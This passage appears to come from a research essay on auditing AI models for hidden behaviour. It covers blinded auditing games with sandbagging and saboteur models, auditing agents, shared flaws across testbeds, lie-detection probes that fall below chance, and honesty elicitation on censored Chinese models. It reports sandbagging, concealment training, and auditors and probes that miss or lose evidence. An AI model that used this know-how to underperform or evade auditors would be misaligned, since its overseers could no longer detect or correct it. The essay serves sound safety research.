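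One of the blue team's false alarms was about Yew, a benign model that was just the reference model with extra layers that did nothing. The team gave Yew a 95% probability of sandbagging, even though it could compare Yew with the reference, which was effectively the same model. It had expected the models to be more capable than the reference, so it grew suspicious when Yew kept repeating commands that had already failed. An automated transcript reader noticed that another benign model, Baobab, had scored 49.9% on a set of science questions, and suggested that Baobab had aimed for almost exactly 50% to look neither weak nor strong.

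The labels may be part of the problem. Nobody had trained Baobab to underperform, yet training it on one correct answer raised its score on the science questions by ten points. Taylor and Bloom, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging [paper]*, concede that their sandbaggers were not structurally different from ordinary models that are poorly prompted, since some change to the prompt improves performance in both cases. They think they should have either trained the benign models on each test beforehand, to remove any such room for improvement, or required the sandbaggers to have some conception of themselves as underperforming.

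After the game, the researchers found that training on a single hacking example would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. The blue team had run out of time to try it. Taylor and colleagues believe this result would have persuaded the blue team, but they warn that it is not strong evidence that the blue team could have won, because after unblinding the researchers knew which model to train and on which test. The result would also have led the blue team to overestimate how much Oak was hiding, since the trigger raised its score by only 13 points.

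The blue team had done much better in a trial game with simpler models. It caught one of two sandbaggers, moderately suspected the other and accused none of the three benign models. So a score in such a game depends on the red team's effort as well as on the detection methods. It also depends on luck, since someone who classified five models by tossing a coin would get one or none right 19% of the time, and two or fewer right half the time. Taylor and colleagues give no detection rates, because ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate them.

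It is also unclear whether these sandbaggers were harder to catch than real ones would be. Taylor and Bloom point out that a real sandbagger would probably have to work out when to underperform, and might do so in text that a monitor could read. But it might also resist the training that so easily restored Cedar's and Oak's performance.

### Letting agents play

People can play a given game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. There are also too few expert auditors to fill many teams. Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, had AI agents play instead. An agent can start from the same state any number of times, so researchers can run it repeatedly with and without a tool to see whether the tool helps.

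Their first agent played Anthropic's game and could question the model, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. It won 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fix on an early idea, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. Combining the findings is itself hard. If ten copies each had an independent 13% chance of being right, at least one would be right about 75% of the time, but the researchers would still need a way to identify the right answer.

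A second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had named. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. The third agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel, looking for anything worrying, and found seven of ten planted behaviours. This result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. A person also had to review the many transcripts the agent flagged as potentially concerning.

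With enough runs, researchers can measure quite precisely how often an agent succeeds on a particular model, and whether a tool helps. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and search by meaning were key to winning Anthropic's game. But the repeated runs add no new models. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so its score may be too high despite their precautions. The agents sometimes failed where a person would not, for example by losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps them may not help human auditors.

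### What the games have contributed to real audits

Anthropic has applied lessons from these exercises to its production models. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues report that methods from the four-team game informed later audits. Bricken and colleagues developed their third agent for the alignment assessment of Claude 4, where it elicited Claude Opus 4's tendency to drift into expressing spiritual bliss when talking to another copy of itself. Anthropic also uses several complex tests that the second agent built.

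These agents can evidently find behaviours in real models, but nobody knows how many others they missed, so we can't estimate their sensitivity from these findings. The bliss also wasn't hidden, since anyone who read the conversations could see it.

A game can also expose a weak step in a real audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran their automated auditor with the settings of a production audit, which produced about 2,100 transcripts. The auditor's overall scores and report revealed only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always marked the other two's incriminating transcripts correctly, but it lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of results. By reading the highest-scoring transcripts, the human auditor found the evidence within the two hours allowed. An audit of a real model could lose evidence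 in the same way, whatever the source of the misbehaviour.

### Designing a game

The targets should include models with nothing to find, since otherwise the game can't measure false alarms. Some of these should be unmodified, and others should have had harmless training of the same kind and amount as the models with planted behaviors.

The game should also use far more targets than past games have. If the blue team finds every planted property, it takes nine planted models to support a claim that sensitivity is above 70%, and 29 to support a claim of above 90%. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 10% likewise takes 29 clean models with no false alarms. These figures assume independent targets, so different people should make them, from different base models. Taylor and colleagues derived both Cedar and Oak from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, so the two count for somewhat less than two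 independent cases.

Before the game begins, the red team should give a referee the answers and the scoring rule in a form that nobody can change later. In the sandbagging game, some people were briefly unsure what counted as a benign model. Such questions are easier to settle before anyone has a stake in the answer.

The scoring rule should also reward investigators for stating their real confidence. Taylor and colleagues think their blue team probably exaggerated its probabilities, because it could win only by giving each sandbagger a probability of at least 90%. The Brier score removes this incentive. It counts a sandbagger as 1 and a benign model as 0, and averages the squared difference between this value and the stated probability. Lower scores are better, and a player gets the best expected score by reporting what it believes. The blue team would have scored 0.63 in the first phase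 and 0.45 in the second, both worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

If the blue team has to describe a hidden behaviour in words, the rules should limit how many descriptions it may submit. Suppose a vague guess, such as "the model is too eager to please", has a 10% chance of matching whatever the red team planted. Five such guesses, if independent, have a 41% chance of at least one match.

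To measure how often a report matches by luck, the team can have graders compare each report with the answers for every model, without telling them which answers belong to which report. Ten planted models with distinct behaviours give ten right pairings and 90 wrong ones. If the graders accept six of the right pairings and nine of the wrong ones, the chance of a lucky match is about 10%, and the blue team probably found about 56% of the behaviours rather than 60%. Anthropic's game hardly needed this check, because a team is very unlikely to list 52 specific biases by luck.

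The blue team should develop its methods on one set of models and play the game on another. Once the team has learned the answers, it can use the game's models for development but not for another test. This also applies to AI investigators, even if an agent starts each run with no memory of the last. The people who improve the agent remember the answers, and if its language model was trained after the answers became public, its training data may include them.

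A blinded auditing game takes a lot of people. Taylor and Bloom found it a strain to split their own group into two sides that kept secrets from each other, and both sides had to rush to be ready on the same day. They would now bring in outsiders to play one side. They would also have preferred several blue teams to a single one that was allowed to do more halfway through.

### From a game to a real audit

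An auditing game measures how often a particular group of investigators, with certain tools and a set amount of time, finds what a particular red team planted. To apply the result to a production model, a team has to assume that a real hidden property would be about as easy to find, and blinding does not support that assumption.

Hidden properties are also likely to be rarer in real models than in games. Suppose investigators have a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10%, and both carry over exactly to real models. In a game where half the models have a planted hidden goal, 89% of their accusations are correct. If only one production model in 50 has a hidden goal, 14% of their accusations are correct. Investigators used to games may therefore be far too confident when they accuse a real model, and nobody will be able to tell them afterwards whether they were right.

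### Planting copies in a real audit

A developer could reduce the gap between game and audit by running the game inside the audit. It would make several copies of the new model it wants to check, plant a hidden behaviour in some and give others harmless training. It would then send the copies and the original through the audit without telling the auditors which is which. Some airports test security staff in a similar way, with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage.

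Suppose the developer includes two planted copies in each of ten audits, and the auditors find 16 of the 20. Their measured sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% interval of 56% to 94%. Unlike a result from an old game, this one comes from the developer's current auditors, tools and models. If the auditors found only eight of the next 20, the developer would have good reason to think its audit had become less sensitive to planted behaviour, perhaps because newer models recognise tests more often. But it would have to check that it hadn't started planting behaviours that are harder to find.

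Treutlein and colleagues came close to this arrangement. They built their saboteurs from a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their human auditor was Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits. But the targets did not include the production version of Sonnet 4.5, which would have stood out because even the two benign models misbehaved more than it did. Treutlein and colleagues say the saboteurs' scores would have made them trivial to spot if the benign models had behaved as well as production models do.

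In a real audit with planted copies, the auditors might likewise recognise the original as the best-behaved model. They would then no longer be blind, and they might search the suspicious copies harder than the model the developer wants to release. Before revealing the answers, the developer can test for this by asking the auditors to guess which model is the original. It should also stop them from comparing the models' activations, because the differences could show which copies had extra training.

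Even if the blinding holds, the 80% measures only how often auditors catch behaviours that the developer knows how to plant. In Treutlein and colleagues' game, the saboteur models sometimes stated their intentions when the auditor wrote the start of their reply. The researchers warn that this technique may work only on models trained as theirs were, although they think the audit would probably have succeeded without it. If auditors find most of the planted copies with a technique like this, the 80% mostly reflects how well they detect traces of the planting.

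If the new model already has a hidden goal, the copies that the developer counts as clean have probably inherited it. An auditor who flags one of them for that goal would be right, but the developer would record a false alarm. The developer should investigate any flags on these copies before dismissing them, especially if the auditors report the same behaviour in several copies.

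## Comparing results across independently built testbeds

A detector may do well in a blinded game because it responds to one red team's way of planting deceptive behavior. To check this, researchers can run the same detector on models that other people built using different methods. Suppose it catches most deceptions by three models, one trained on example conversations, one on invented documents, and one through a game that rewards deception. If deception is all these models have in common, it is the most likely reason the detector flags them all.

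The population biologist Richard Levins made this argument about simplified models of nature. Every such model is wrong about something, but if models with different errors all give the same result, the errors probably don't produce it. Bycroft (2010), in *Going Outside the Model*, quotes Levins's summary from 1966: "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Testbeds are "lies" in the same sense, since each differs from the target system in some way.

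The argument works only if the testbeds are independent, and Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish two senses of the word. Evidence is *ontically* independent if the methods behind it use different materials, assumptions or theories. It is *probabilistically* independent if, once we know whether the hypothesis is true, one result gives no further information about the other. The argument needs probabilistic independence, which ontic independence does not guarantee. For example, two groups could use different base models and planting methods, yet both write their deceptive conversations as emergencies. A detector that recognises emergencies would then pass on both testbeds.

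Such a mistake can last for decades. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists believed they had found a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome. They saw it with electron and light microscopes, after preparing the bacteria in several ways, and one researcher claimed to have seen it in living bacteria by using a special stain. Biochemists were still trying to work out its function in the 1970s. Most scientists now think mesosomes are an artefact, partly because of what they saw when they prepared bacteria by newer methods.

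### What AI testbeds share

AI testbeds have a good deal in common, even when different groups publish them.

| Shared feature | How it could make a detector pass everywhere | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The detector relies on how one model represents things | AuditBench's main models, Slocum and colleagues' main false-belief models, both of AISI's sandbaggers and the replica of Anthropic's game all come from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
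| Planting method | Narrow fine-tuning leaves the same marks each time | Slocum and colleagues and AuditBench both train on invented documents |
| Data generator | The training texts share a style | AuditBench made its documents with Slocum and colleagues' software, and Claude models wrote them |
| Judge model | One model makes the same labelling mistakes on every testbed | Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped to generate AuditBench's conversations and also decided which replies were confessions |
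| Research group | The same people decide what a hidden behaviour looks like | Samuel Marks and Rowan Wang co-wrote AuditBench, Slocum and colleagues' paper and Wang and colleagues' lie-detection tests |

A team can fill in a table like this for its own testbeds, and any row whose entries all match indicates a possible shared flaw. Some matches are harmless. Stegenga and Menon note that two microscopes may both rely on wave optics without weakening the evidence, because nobody seriously doubts wave optics. If the target system is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, it helps that the testbeds are too.

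### One set of behaviours, built four ways

AuditBench shows how much it can matter how a testbed is built. For each of their 14 behaviours, Sheshadri and colleagues built four models, one for each combination of two planting methods and two levels of concealment training. The mild level trained the model to conceal the behaviour, and the strict level also penalised confessions.

An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then examined every model. It could always chat with the model and usually had one extra tool. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool, and counted a run as a success if any of its ten final guesses matched the planted behaviour. Its average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models trained on documents with mild concealment, but only 22.2% on models trained on conversations with strict concealment.

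The ranking of the tools also differed between testbeds. The next table compares the agent's success with and without them. White-box tools read or alter the target model's activations. In scaffolded text completion, a second AI model writes many text openings, and the target continues them outside the usual chat format.

| Planting and concealment | White-box tools, on average | Scaffolded text completion |
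|---|---|---|
| Documents, mild | Raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% | 86.6% success |
| Documents, strict | Lowered success by 3.5 points | 82.6% success |
| Conversations, mild | Changed success by less than one point | Modest gain |
| Conversations, strict | Lowered success by 3.8 points | Gain of at most 2.1 points |

A researcher who had tested white-box tools on all 14 behaviours, but only on models from the first row, would have concluded that the tools help. Because those models share a configuration, the 14 behaviours are not 14 separate tests, and the benefit disappears when the configuration changes. Scaffolded text completion was the best tool overall, with 58.0% success against 35.5% for chatting alone, but most of its advantage came from the half of the models trained on documents. Those models were trained to continue documents, so it isn't surprising that they reveal their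 behaviour when asked to continue one.

The difference may not be due entirely to how hard the models are to audit. Sheshadri and colleagues had tuned their tools on 12 models, all with mild concealment, so some of the drop under strict concealment may come from the tuning. They also didn't ensure that a behaviour was equally strong in all four models that had it, and a model that flatters people constantly is easier to catch than one that does so occasionally.

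It can also matter whether a transfer claim is about a tool or the investigator using it. On a model that secretly cheated on programming tests, one white-box tool picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigating agent kept asking general questions about coding despite this clue. Another tool, which steered models towards honesty, lowered the agent's overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%. The steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed up on these false admissions.

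### When the behaviour is equally strong

To separate the strength of a behaviour from how easily it can be detected, researchers need models that show the same behaviour equally often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built such a set of 61 models for *The Model Organism Lottery*, using two small open models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. Each had one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines when the topic was military.

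They planted each quirk in seven ways. One used invented documents, one used example conversations, and one used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to favour one reply over the other in each pair. Three more repeated these methods with an equal amount of unrelated text mixed in. For the seventh, which they call integrated training, they altered part of the data OLMo's developers had used for their own DPO stage and reran that stage. The model then acquired its quirk along with its ordinary behaviour, which is probably closer to how a real model would acquire one.

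The researchers adjusted the training until each quirk appeared about equally often in all its variants. With a few exceptions, each variant's rate was within six percentage points of the integrated version's. They then applied four white-box methods. One was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.

Within most quirks, some variants were still far easier to detect than others. The planting method that was easiest to detect for one quirk was often not the easiest for another, and changing the base model sometimes changed the order of the methods too. When the researchers gave models the submarine habit with synthetic data instead of data adapted from existing sources, the habit was equally strong but consistently harder to detect.

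These results also weaken the case for mixing ordinary text into the training data, which Minder and colleagues found to be a remedy for the marks of narrow fine-tuning. In eight comparisons using an activation oracle, Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing made the quirk clearly harder to detect in two, made it clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four. So a team can't assume that mixed training data makes a model a harder test.

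Two kinds of model were more predictably difficult. One came from integrated training, which gave the lowest or nearly the lowest scores for activation oracles and steering with every quirk. The other came from *distillation*, in which the researchers trained an untreated model on conversations produced by one of the quirky models. They made 96 of these student models, each from a different base model than its teacher's. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the original models, 16.3% of the time in the students overall, and 5.6% of the time in students of DPO-trained teachers.

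Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original models may be easy to read partly because their training texts were unnatural. A student trains only on its teacher's ordinary replies, not on those texts. If this is right, much of what white-box methods detect in ordinary model organisms is a trace of the training data's writing style.

The models were very small and the quirks harmless, so the percentages should not be applied to a frontier model that deceives people. Two models that show a quirk equally often may still differ in other ways. The study does give good reason to doubt any result that rests on a single planting method, but it provides no formula for correcting one. The order in which a model saw its training data made little difference, so the variation is probably not just noise, but the researchers checked this only for the cake-baking beliefs, which were hard to detect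 anyway.

### A contest in which probes fell below chance

Lie detectors show the same pattern on larger models. In July 2026, 19 teams competed in Aletheia's Quest, a contest in which a statement counted as a lie if the model believed it to be false. EleutherAI, a research group that led the contest for most of the month, published an account of it. The detectors had to work on three families of models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, and on two collections of conversations, Iris and Notus.

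The table gives the AUROC of four detectors that the organisers supplied as baselines. A score of 0.5 is chance, and a score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

| Detector | Iris, Nemotron | Iris, Qwen | Iris, Gemma | Notus, Nemotron | Notus, Qwen | Notus, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reading the transcript | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
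| Mean probe | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The judge succeeded on three unrelated model families in Iris but did little better than guessing on Notus. Testing only on Iris would have made the agreement look stronger than it was, because the three results share a collection of conversations. The follow-up probe was nearly perfect on Qwen and useless on Nemotron with conversations from the same collection.

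The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.34 on Gemma, which is worse than chance and would mislead a team that didn't know about it. A team with labels could reverse the probe's scores and get 0.66. But the same probe scored 0.71 on Notus with the same model family, so reversing its scores there would have been a mistake. Without labels from the target system, a team can't tell whether to reverse them.

EleutherAI tested this more widely after the contest by running five probes on a large collection of deception datasets. Each probe gave significantly reversed results on at least one dataset unlike those it was trained on. EleutherAI thinks the probes pick up real signals connected with lying in particular settings, but these signals mean something different elsewhere.

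EleutherAI's best detectors reached a mean AUROC of 0.926 without access to the models' internals and 0.945 with it. These scores probably somewhat overestimate how well the detectors would perform elsewhere, because teams could submit a new detector every 30 minutes and see its score on Iris and Notus, and EleutherAI tried about 290 variants. The organisers had not yet announced the results on their hidden test data when EleutherAI wrote its account.

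EleutherAI also found a way for a judge to succeed on many testbeds without detecting anything about the speaker. The researchers asked Gemma several hundred trivia questions five times each. They kept 60 that it always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired every question with the same reply from Gemma, that it doesn't know the answer. This reply is a lie for the first 60 questions and true for the others. Three judges from different families distinguished the lies from the true replies with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76, even though the replies were identical.

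They could do this because language models tend to know the same things. Whether the judge itself could answer the question was an even better guide, with an AUROC of about 0.82. When one of the two models didn't know an answer, the other also failed about 96% of the time, compared with about 23% across all questions.

Most of the lies in the contest's development data were false statements about well-known facts, such as the capital of Wyoming. A judge can catch these on any model family by checking the facts. This won't work on a model that lies about its own goals, because the judge has no independent knowledge of those goals to compare with the answer. Adding a fourth model family to a testbed made up mostly of factual lies would not reveal this limitation.

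### How much four passes are worth

A calculation shows how much damage a shared flaw can do. Suppose a method that transfers to the target system has a 0.9 probability of passing any testbed, and a method that does not transfer has a 0.3 probability. A pass is then three times as likely if the method transfers, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the odds that the method transfers by this ratio gives the odds after a pass.

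If the testbeds are probabilistically independent, the ratios multiply, so four passes raise the odds by a factor of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. A team that first gave its method a 20% chance of transferring (odds of 1 to 4) would now give it a chance of about 95% (odds of 81 to 4).

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the testbeds share a flaw that makes the method pass on all of them, whether or not it transfers. The probability of four passes becomes:

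- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9⁴ = 0.725 if the method transfers
- 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3⁴ = 0.206 if it does not

The ratio of these is about 3.5 instead of 81, and the team should be only 47% confident that its method transfers.

| Testbeds passed | Odds multiplied by, if independent | With a 20% chance of a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 27 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 81 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 2.4 |

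Here, ten passes are weaker evidence than three that the method transfers. Even a method that transfers should fail about one sound testbed in ten, so a long unbroken run is a sign that a shared flaw is making the testbeds too easy. The team would gain much more by making such a flaw less likely than by adding testbeds. If it could reduce the chance of a shared flaw from 20% to 2%, four passes would multiply the odds that the method transfers by about 24.

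The 20% is only an illustration, and nobody knows the right figure for any real group of testbeds. But a team that claims the full 81 is assuming the figure is zero, which is hard to believe when most of its testbeds come from the same base model.

### Whether agreement is evidence about the target

Some philosophers doubt that agreement among models is evidence. In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993), Orzack and Sober objected that Levins seemed to be confirming claims about nature without observing it. If we knew that one of the models was true, any result they all shared would also be true. But we usually don't know this, and the agreement may only reflect something the models have in common.

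Part of this objection doesn't apply to testbeds. A team that runs a detector on a trained network observes the result, and the detector could have failed. But these observations are all about testbeds, so the objection does apply to generalizing from testbeds to the target.

The philosopher Michael Weisberg defends Levins in *Robustness Analysis*. He argues that agreement among models supports a conditional claim: any system with a certain structure will tend to show a certain result. Researchers must check separately whether the real system has that structure. For a probe, the conditional might be that if a model represents true and false statements differently in a certain part of its activations, the probe will catch its lies. The team can check part of this on the target without any confirmed lies, by showing it simple statements that everyone knows to be true or false. If the probe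 can't separate the true ones from the false ones, the team has a reason to doubt the transfer claim. Even if it can, the target may represent its own lies differently.

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske suggested another check in 1959, for personality tests. They argued that researchers should measure several traits by several methods. Scores for the same trait from different methods should agree, which is called convergent validity. They should also agree more closely than scores for different traits from the same method. Otherwise, the scores mostly reflect the method.

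A team can do the same with planted properties. Suppose it tests a detector for secret loyalties on models with a secret loyalty and on models that only flatter people. The table shows the share of each group that the detector flags.

| | Planted with documents | Planted with conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Secret loyalty | 80% | 30% |
| Flattery | 60% | 5% |

The detector responds more to whether a model was trained on documents than to whether it has a secret loyalty. It flags twice as many flattering models trained on documents as loyal models trained on conversations. It does respond to loyalty a little, because it flags more loyal models than flattering ones in both columns. If the team had tested only the loyal models, it might have concluded that the detector works but is less sensitive to loyalties planted with conversations.

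### Estimating error rates from agreement alone

A team with two quite different detectors and no labels can also sometimes estimate both detectors' error rates on the target system itself from how often they agree. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed how to do this for medical tests.

The team runs both detectors on two sets of conversations with different rates of deception. For the coding assistant, one set could contain routine tasks and the other could contain impossible ones. The six unknowns are the sensitivity and false-positive rate of each detector and the prevalence of deception in each set. Each conversation falls into one of four groups: flagged by both detectors, only the first, only the second, or neither. The four counts add up to the size of the set, so each set provides three free counts. Two sets provide six, which is just enough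 to solve for the six unknowns.

For example, the share of conversations that both detectors flag is:

sensitivity₁ × sensitivity₂ × prevalence + false-positive rate₁ × false-positive rate₂ × (1 − prevalence)

Hui and Walter tried the method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. An earlier study had given both tests to 362 patients whose tuberculosis had been confirmed by growing the bacteria in a laboratory, and it found that the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The method's estimates were within 0.4 percentage points of these figures, although it used no confirmed cases.

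The method works only under the assumptions that *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* sets out. The prevalence of deception must differ between the two sets, and each detector must have the same error rates in both. The detectors' errors must also be independent, so that if a conversation is deceptive, one detector missing it does not make the other more likely to miss it.

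The equations also have a second solution, in which "deceptive" and "honest" change places. Hui and Walter choose between the two by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. That assumption is safe for an established tuberculosis test, but the contest results show that it isn't safe for a probe. The team needs at least one detector that it has good reason to believe is better than chance.

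The assumption of independent errors is the most likely to fail. Take the earlier model whose deceptions were half careless and half careful. Suppose a probe and a transcript judge each catch 90% of the careless deceptions and 20% of the careful ones, or 55% overall. For simplicity, suppose also that neither ever flags an honest conversation.

| | Impossible tasks | Routine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
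| Deceptive conversations | 2,000 | 400 |
| Flagged by both | 850 | 170 |
| Flagged only by the probe | 250 | 50 |
| Flagged only by the judge | 250 | 50 |
| Flagged by neither | 8,650 | 9,730 |

The team sees every row except the second. In the first set, the judge flags 1,100 conversations, and the probe flags 850 of those (77%). If the errors were independent, 77% would be the probe's sensitivity. Hui and Walter's method gives a sensitivity of 77% for both detectors and estimates 1,424 deceptive conversations instead of 2,000. The team would conclude that the two detectors together had missed about 74 deceptions, when they had missed 650.

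The team couldn't detect the error from the counts, because the wrong answer fits both sets perfectly. Researchers often add another population to get more free counts than unknowns. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests*, which compares tests for the virus behind COVID-19, uses three populations, giving nine free counts for seven unknowns. But in this example the wrong answer would fit a third set just as well, as long as half of its deceptions were careless. Collecting more conversations wouldn't reveal the error either.

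Medical tests have the same weakness, since severe cases of a disease are often easier for every test to find. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, simulated five tests with related errors. When they analysed the results as if the errors were independent, the estimated error rates were biased, and the uncertainty ranges too often missed the true values. They recommend allowing for related errors even when researchers are unsure whether there are any. With two detectors and two sets, a team can't allow for related errors from the counts alone, because it has already used all six.

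It helps to choose detectors that have as little in common as possible. A probe and a judge may both miss careful lies, while a script that compares the assistant's report with its logs doesn't depend on how well the assistant lies. Sample size is less of an obstacle than it is in medicine. *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity*, a paper on tuberculosis in cattle, calculates that estimating a sensitivity of 70% to within about five points would take about 50,000 samples. A developer can easily run two detectors on 50,000 conversations.

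The team also has to ask what the two detectors agree about. Hui and Walter's method estimates how well each detector detects the hidden category that explains their agreement, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that this category is deception. If a probe and a judge both respond to role-play, the method may accurately estimate how well the detectors detect role-play rather than deception.

### Choosing the next testbed

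A team whose method has passed four testbeds will learn most from a fifth that the method has a real chance of failing. In the earlier example, the team was 47% confident after four passes on testbeds that might share a flaw. If the fifth testbed could also have that flaw, the method has about a 95% chance of passing, and a pass would lower the team's confidence slightly, to 45%. If the fifth testbed can't have the flaw, the chance of a pass is only 58%. A pass would then raise the team's confidence to 72%, and a failure would reduce it to 11%.

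The team should therefore identify the features its successful testbeds share and consider which of them the detector is most likely using. For a white-box method that has passed on models trained with invented documents, a good next test is a model distilled from a DPO-trained teacher, which Szablewski and colleagues recommend as a cheap and difficult case. A judge that has caught false statements about geography should be tested on lies about things only the speaker could know, such as which files an agent opened. A probe that has worked on models told to lie should be tested on models trained to lie, since Cooney and colleagues found that detectors using activations did much worse on those.

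The team could also ask a sceptical colleague to build the fifth testbed and say in advance why they expect the detector to fail on it. The people who built the detector will tend to think of the tests they designed it to pass.

The testbed still has to resemble the target in the feature expected to make the detector fail. Almost any detector will fail on a model that produces gibberish, but that failure isn't evidence about a production model. Before running the test, the team should write down whether the target might have the feature. Suppose a probe then fails on distilled models. If the developer trained the target partly on another model's outputs, the team has to give up its claim about the target or find better evidence for it. Otherwise, the team can keep the claim but should add that it doesn't cover distilled models.

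## Using real models whose hidden behaviour is already known

Even when a team varies its testbeds, someone has built each one to contain the property. A natural experiment avoids this by using a real model whose hidden behaviour is already known from another source. It tests a transfer claim more directly than a testbed can, but few suitable models exist, and their hidden behaviours are mostly simpler than the ones auditors worry about.

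### Four conditions

A natural experiment is most useful when it meets four conditions:

1. **Nobody planted the behaviour for research.** A company may have trained it in on purpose, as with censorship, as long as it wasn't making a test for auditors.
2. **People know about the behaviour from a source independent of the method.** Otherwise the method is being checked against its own output.
3. **Nobody tuned the method on this behaviour.** A prompt that researchers improved until it exposed one model's secret may not expose another's.
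4. **There is a comparison model without the behaviour.** If an auditing tool says that a censored model is hiding something, and says the same of an uncensored one, it hasn't detected the censorship.

Even a case that meets all four is still only one model, however many questions researchers ask it.

### The censored Chinese models

The best-documented case is the set of Chinese models that Casademunt and colleagues studied. They worked mostly on Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

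The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions, 80 on each of 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Tibet and the Great Leap Forward. The questions often used indirect language so that the models wouldn't refuse to answer. Qwen3-32B answered every question five times, and another model scored the answers from 0 for misinformation to 100 for accuracy, with 50 for a refusal. The researchers kept 100 questions, ten for tuning and 90 for the test. These were mostly ones that Qwen answers falsely, because a refusal scored higher than a falsehood.

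The 1,500 or so facts used to check the answers came from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model that answers such questions accurately. For example, a question about how people remember the Tiananmen Square protests had facts about candles and the man who stood in front of the tanks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then identified which facts each answer mentioned or contradicted. It also scored each answer's overall honesty from 0 to 100, based on accuracy and completeness.

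An average answer from Qwen3-32B mentioned 45% of the facts, and 37% of its answers contradicted at least one. Across ten answers to each question, however, it stated 69% of the facts more often than it contradicted them, so the model evidently contained much more of the information than a single answer showed. The smaller model produced only 26% of the facts over ten answers, but 73% after training on general examples of honesty. Those examples were unrelated to the censored subjects, so the model can't have learned the facts from them.

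### Which methods drew out the truth

The researchers tried eight ways of getting more honest answers:

- **Few-shot prompting** puts 16 earlier exchanges in front of the question, in which the same model answered general-knowledge questions truthfully.
- **Next-token completion** drops the chat format and has the model continue a document. The document shows a "censored Chinese AI system" evading the question, then begins a reply from an "Unbiased AI".
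- **Steering** adds a direction associated with truthfulness to the model's activations.
- **Abliteration** removes the direction in its activations that is associated with refusing requests.
- **Assistant prefill** writes the first words of the model's reply, and **user prefill** writes the first words of the user's next message. The model continues from there.
- **A system prompt** tells the model to be honest or to act as a neutral encyclopedia.
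- **Honesty fine-tuning** trains the model on conversations in which an assistant says truthfully whether its previous answer was honest.

| Method | Honesty score, Qwen3-32B | Honesty score, Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 17.2 |
| Few-shot prompting | 66.1 | 25.8 |
| Next-token completion | 62.9 | 34.8 |
| Steering | 59.5 | 25.9 |
| Abliteration | 55.2 | 26.1 |
| Assistant prefill | 53.4 | 23.1 |
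| System prompt | 52.3 | 19.8 |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 40.2 |
| User prefill | 37.9 | 15.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 94.0 |

Seven of the eight methods helped both models, but none performed nearly as well as GPT-4.1-mini. The comparison favours GPT-4.1-mini because the list of facts came from its own answers.

Some of the methods may work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Few-shot prompting helped a good deal even when the earlier exchanges were random chat unrelated to truthfulness. Training on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful, but training on the same questions with answers from DeepSeek, another Chinese model, did not. The researchers suggest that the original answers may have led the models to adopt non-Chinese values. The reason may not matter to an auditor who only wants the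 information, but it matters for a transfer claim, because a method that works by disrupting weak censorship might do nothing against a secret that a model keeps more robustly.

In next-token completion, the model reads a document explicitly about a censored Chinese AI. An auditor who didn't know what the model was hiding could not have written that document. The researchers chose it over two others that didn't mention censorship because it did best on the ten development questions. Its success is good evidence that the model has the information, but much weaker evidence that the method would uncover a secret nobody suspects. Few-shot prompting and honesty fine-tuning are fairer tests because neither uses anything about the censored subjects, although the researchers also chose the settings for both methods using those ten questions.

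### Which methods caught the falsehoods

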